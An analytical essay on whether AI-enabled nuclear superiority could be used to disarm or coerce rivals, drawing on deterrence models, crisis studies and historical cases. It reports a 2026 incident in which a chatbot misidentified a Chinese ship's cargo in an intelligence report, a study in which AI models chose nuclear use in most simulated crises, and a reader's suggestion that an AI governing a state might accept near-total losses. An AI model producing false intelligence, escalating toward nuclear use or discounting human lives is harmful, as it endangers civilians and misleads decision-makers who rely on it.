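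A simple model shows where the schools part. A president who gains $V$ if the rival backs down, and loses $C$ if there is a war, will accept a probability of war up to

$$p^* = \frac{V}{V + C}.$$

Suppose he values winning a dispute as much as he would value saving one city.

| How he counts losses | Highest risk he accepts if war costs 20 cities | Highest risk if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every city counts equally | 4.8% ($C = 20$) | 33% ($C = 2$) |
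| The first cities count for almost everything | 3.8% ($C = 25$) | 4.8% ($C = 20$) |

A rival with a stake ten times as large as the president's and a hundred cities to lose will accept about a 9% risk of losing them. If the president counts every city equally, damage limitation lets him hold out where he would otherwise give way. If the first cities lost count for almost everything, he gives way with or without it. Engineering can't settle which of these describes him. Winter-Levy calls the question political, because what a country finds unacceptable depends on the stakes and the leader.

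The model also assumes that the rival does not respond. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States should give up trying to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack, partly because the attempt would increase the pressure to escalate in a crisis.

### Does superiority win crises?

Two statistical studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions. Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, counting each side of each pair of opponents separately, for 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its main goals in just over half of its cases, and the side with fewer in about one in seven. The result held when he controlled for conventional strength and for which side had more at stake.

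Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for non-nuclear states. In their 2017 book, they added several hundred territorial disputes and some case studies, and also found no reliable benefit from having the larger arsenal.

The studies measure different things. In Kroenig's data a state can win by keeping what it already has, as the United States did in Berlin, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann count only successful demands for change. Superiority might therefore help a state hold its ground without helping it take anything or dictate terms. Kroenig's sample also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, because each pair appears twice and pairs in the same crisis are not independent. The United States was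 the superior side in many of the pairs, so the effect of its warheads is hard to separate from the effects of its navy, money and allies.

The two sides also disagree about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and Moscow withdrew its missiles. But Washington secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey, and six of Kennedy's senior officials wrote in 1982 that the crisis had shown "the insignificance of nuclear superiority" against forces that could survive and retaliate. Neither dataset has a case in which one state could nearly disarm another that had hundreds of long-range missiles, so there is little evidence either way on whether a leader would act on an AI-sized advantage.

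### One flaw that defeats the whole estimate

The arithmetic of independent survivors flatters an attacker, because it lets confidence climb towards 100% as each weapon improves. Suppose there is also a probability $f$ that the plan contains one flaw nobody has noticed, such as a type of decoy that fools every sensor. If the flaw exists, some launchers survive. The chance of destroying all $N$ launchers, each with probability $p$, is then

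$$P = (1 - f)\,p^N.$$

For Russia's 198 mobile launchers and a 10% chance of such a flaw:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all, no shared flaw | With a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

If an attack plan has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would make it fail, even perfectly reliable weapons give the attacker only a 90% chance of success. Past a certain point, spending more on reliability adds almost nothing, and only finding the flaw would help. If the attacks on silos, launchers, submarines and the command network each had an independent 10% chance of such a flaw, all four would go as planned about 66% of the time, though a missile shield might compensate if one failed.

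The ten per cent figure is illustrative, but such flaws do occur. In October 1962 the CIA estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. The actual number was more than 40,000. The CIA also never located the nuclear warheads on the island. About a hundred of these were for short-range weapons that Soviet units might have used against the invasion the Joint Chiefs were urging. American officials learned of those short-range warheads only in 1992.

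People normally find out how reliable a procedure is by rehearsing it. To be 95% sure that it fails less than 10% of the time, an engineer needs 29 trials in a row without a failure, and about 300 to be as sure that it fails less than 1% of the time. A state cannot rehearse a disarming strike, which is why Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distrusts any estimate of its odds of success.

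Fearon somewhat understates the attacker's ability to test parts of the plan. The attacker could use its AI to hunt its own submarines while a separate team devised countermeasures to defeat the search. Every countermeasure the team thought of would make $f$ smaller. But the rival has a team too, which might think of countermeasures the attacker's team missed, and those are the ones that matter.

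### When an AI system reports certainty

Lalwani asks what a president would do if an adviser told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. A sensible president would ask how often the system would report that certainty when it was wrong.

Suppose the president starts out thinking it equally likely that the system has found everything and that China has a hidden force. If the system has found everything, it reports certainty 99% of the time. If there is a hidden force, the system usually picks up some trace of it and reports certainty only 20% of the time. After a report of certainty, the president should be about 83% confident that the system has found everything. But if China has hidden the force so well that it leaves no trace, the system will report certainty 99% of the time either way, and the president should stay at 50%. A more intelligent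 system would not help if the data contain no sign of what is missing.

Asking several agencies may not help either. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, which summarises a commentary by someone who has studied crisis decisions, warns of "synthetic consensus", in which agencies agree because they use the same models and overlapping data. If three independent teams each had a 20% chance of missing a hidden force, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. If they shared a model, the chance could be close to 20%. The commentary also argues against relying on a single probability. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden in 2011, President Obama's advisers disagreed widely about whether he was in the compound, and one blended percentage would have hidden why. Obama ordered the raid anyway, but a mistake would have meant embarrassment for him and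 perhaps the loss of some soldiers.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error nearly led American forces to seize a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The forces had received a report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot details of the cargo, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely.

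Biddle's commentary in The Intercept, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026), argues that the episode could have led to human extinction. That goes well beyond the reporting, which rests on unnamed sources. One of them said it "almost started a war", but the Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst had used or what the ship was carrying. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, but it would not necessarily have started a war. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. The Chinese government was furious, but the dispute did not escalate further.

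The way the mistake gained authority does carry over. By the time commanders saw the chatbot's guess, it looked like any other report, and people caught the error only because they had time to check. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* adds that one source knew of similar errors elsewhere in American intelligence, and that no single set of rules governs the tools.

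Some leaders may consult AI directly rather than wait for the agencies. Elbalad News, an Egyptian outlet, relays a *Time* report that President Trump spent hours asking the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture, weeks before he ordered it. Grok's answers described Maduro as very unpopular.

### Why the United States held back

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to disarm or coerce the Soviet Union in any sustained way. People who expect restraint often cite this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the monopoly gave the United States little advantage at first. It had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet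 industry. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to leave its army unable to overrun Western Europe.

American leaders also thought they had time. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman also had moral objections, telling his advisers in 1948 that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Winter-Levy adds that officials did not think the public would tolerate a surprise attack or want the country to be seen as the aggressor.

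The question of preventive war came up again once the American nuclear advantage began to shrink. In a 1953 memorandum, President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the most favourable moment. By the end of 1954 his government had formally ruled out preventive war.

The closest match to a near-complete advantage is the American position during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, and a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, worked out how a few dozen bombers might destroy Soviet long-range forces on the ground. He thought the plan had a fair chance of working. But the Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy that some Soviet weapons would probably hit the United States even if it struck first, and a few could have killed millions of Americans. Kennedy questioned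 the plan closely and did not carry it out. His decision fits Jervis's view of how leaders weigh the loss of cities, although the crisis ended without forcing him to choose between a strike and defeat.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this record to the nuclear taboo. Surveys suggest that public commitment to the taboo is weak. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans about a hypothetical war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill two million civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers. About 59% said they would approve. Small warheads with little fallout might weaken the taboo further.

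AI advisers might not strengthen a leader's restraint. The Slovak article *Umelá inteligencia prenikla do sveta vojny* (interez.sk) reports on a study led by Kenneth Payne, a professor in London, that set leading AI models against each other in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of them. Because that figure includes limited battlefield use and a model in a game has nothing to lose, it is weak evidence of what the same model would advise a real president.

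### Other leaders, and worse moments

Governments have been much less restrained when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. No state has tried to disarm by force another that already had usable nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than the taboo on using nuclear weapons does, since the attackers used conventional weapons. This implies that restraint would weaken as an attacker grew more confident of avoiding retaliation.

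Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely because few leaders would find the gain worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a leader would lose 50 cities if the rival fired first. If he struck first, he would lose none if the plan worked and 50 if it had the hidden flaw described above. With a 10% chance of the flaw, he would lose five cities on average by striking first. Waiting would be worse than that if he believed there was more than a 10% chance that the rival would fire. In peacetime he would put that chance near zero and do nothing, but in the second week of a war over Taiwan he might put it higher. The rival's leaders would know this, since they can do the same calculation.

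Winter-Levy argues that a leader might not use an advantage before it disappears because the alternatives are not equally clear. Everyone knows roughly what a nuclear war would be like, but the consequences of letting a rival catch up in AI are vague and in the future.

### Coercion without an attack

A state might never need to strike if its rival believed it could. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true.

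In 1969 the Soviet Union and China fought over their border, and Soviet officials hinted at a strike on China's nuclear facilities. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had no missile that could reach Moscow. In October its leaders left Beijing for fear of an attack, put their forces on high alert and, within days, opened the border talks that Moscow had wanted. The threat brought China to the talks, but the Soviet Union gained little from it. The two governments did not settle most of the border until 1991, and China moved closer to the United States.

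Bluffing about superiority worked less well than having it. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans believed him. He won no concession on Berlin, and the United States built more missiles. In October 1961 Washington announced that it knew how few missiles he had. A year later he was putting missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the shortfall. Publicising superiority can therefore also push the weaker side into acting recklessly.

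Revealing a secret way of finding launchers, like revealing a secret cyber weapon, would invite countermeasures. Green and Long (2019) argue that revealing a secret capability makes most sense when the other side cannot easily counter it or when the owner can replace it.

### Leaders who discount losses

Some leaders have claimed not to mind the losses of a nuclear war. In 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that such a war might kill half of mankind, but that the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. During the Cuban crisis Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded. Mao was fairly cautious once he had his own weapons, and Khrushchev refused Castro, which suggests that such talk is a poor guide to action, although it would take only one leader who meant it to start a war.

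Automation might make leaders more indifferent to their own country's losses. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a reader points out that AI systems and their infrastructure could be spread out and restored from backups, so an AI in charge of a state might accept 99% destruction of its own side if the enemy were eliminated. The essayist replies that the same applies to governments to a lesser degree. The more a state values what it already has, the larger the lead it needs before an attack makes sense, and a democratic United States would want to be almost certain of escaping a catastrophic response. But once machines do the work, leaders who are safe themselves no longer need their civilians in order to stay powerful. He expects this to lead to riskier bargaining more than to planned nuclear wars.

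If an automated economy doubled every year, losing half of it to retaliation would set it back one year, and losing 90% a little over three. A government that cared only about its position in twenty years might find that tolerable. But it would have to be sure that the surviving tenth included the power stations, chip factories and ports that the rest depended on, and a retaliating state would target those.

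The victim can also change what it threatens. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership and its means of control, because his advisers thought Soviet leaders valued these more than their cities. A rival facing an automated state could threaten its data centres and its rulers' bunkers with the few warheads it had left. But bunkers are hard to destroy and the data centres might be too numerous, so a few surviving warheads might no longer be enough to deter a ruler who cared only about these targets.
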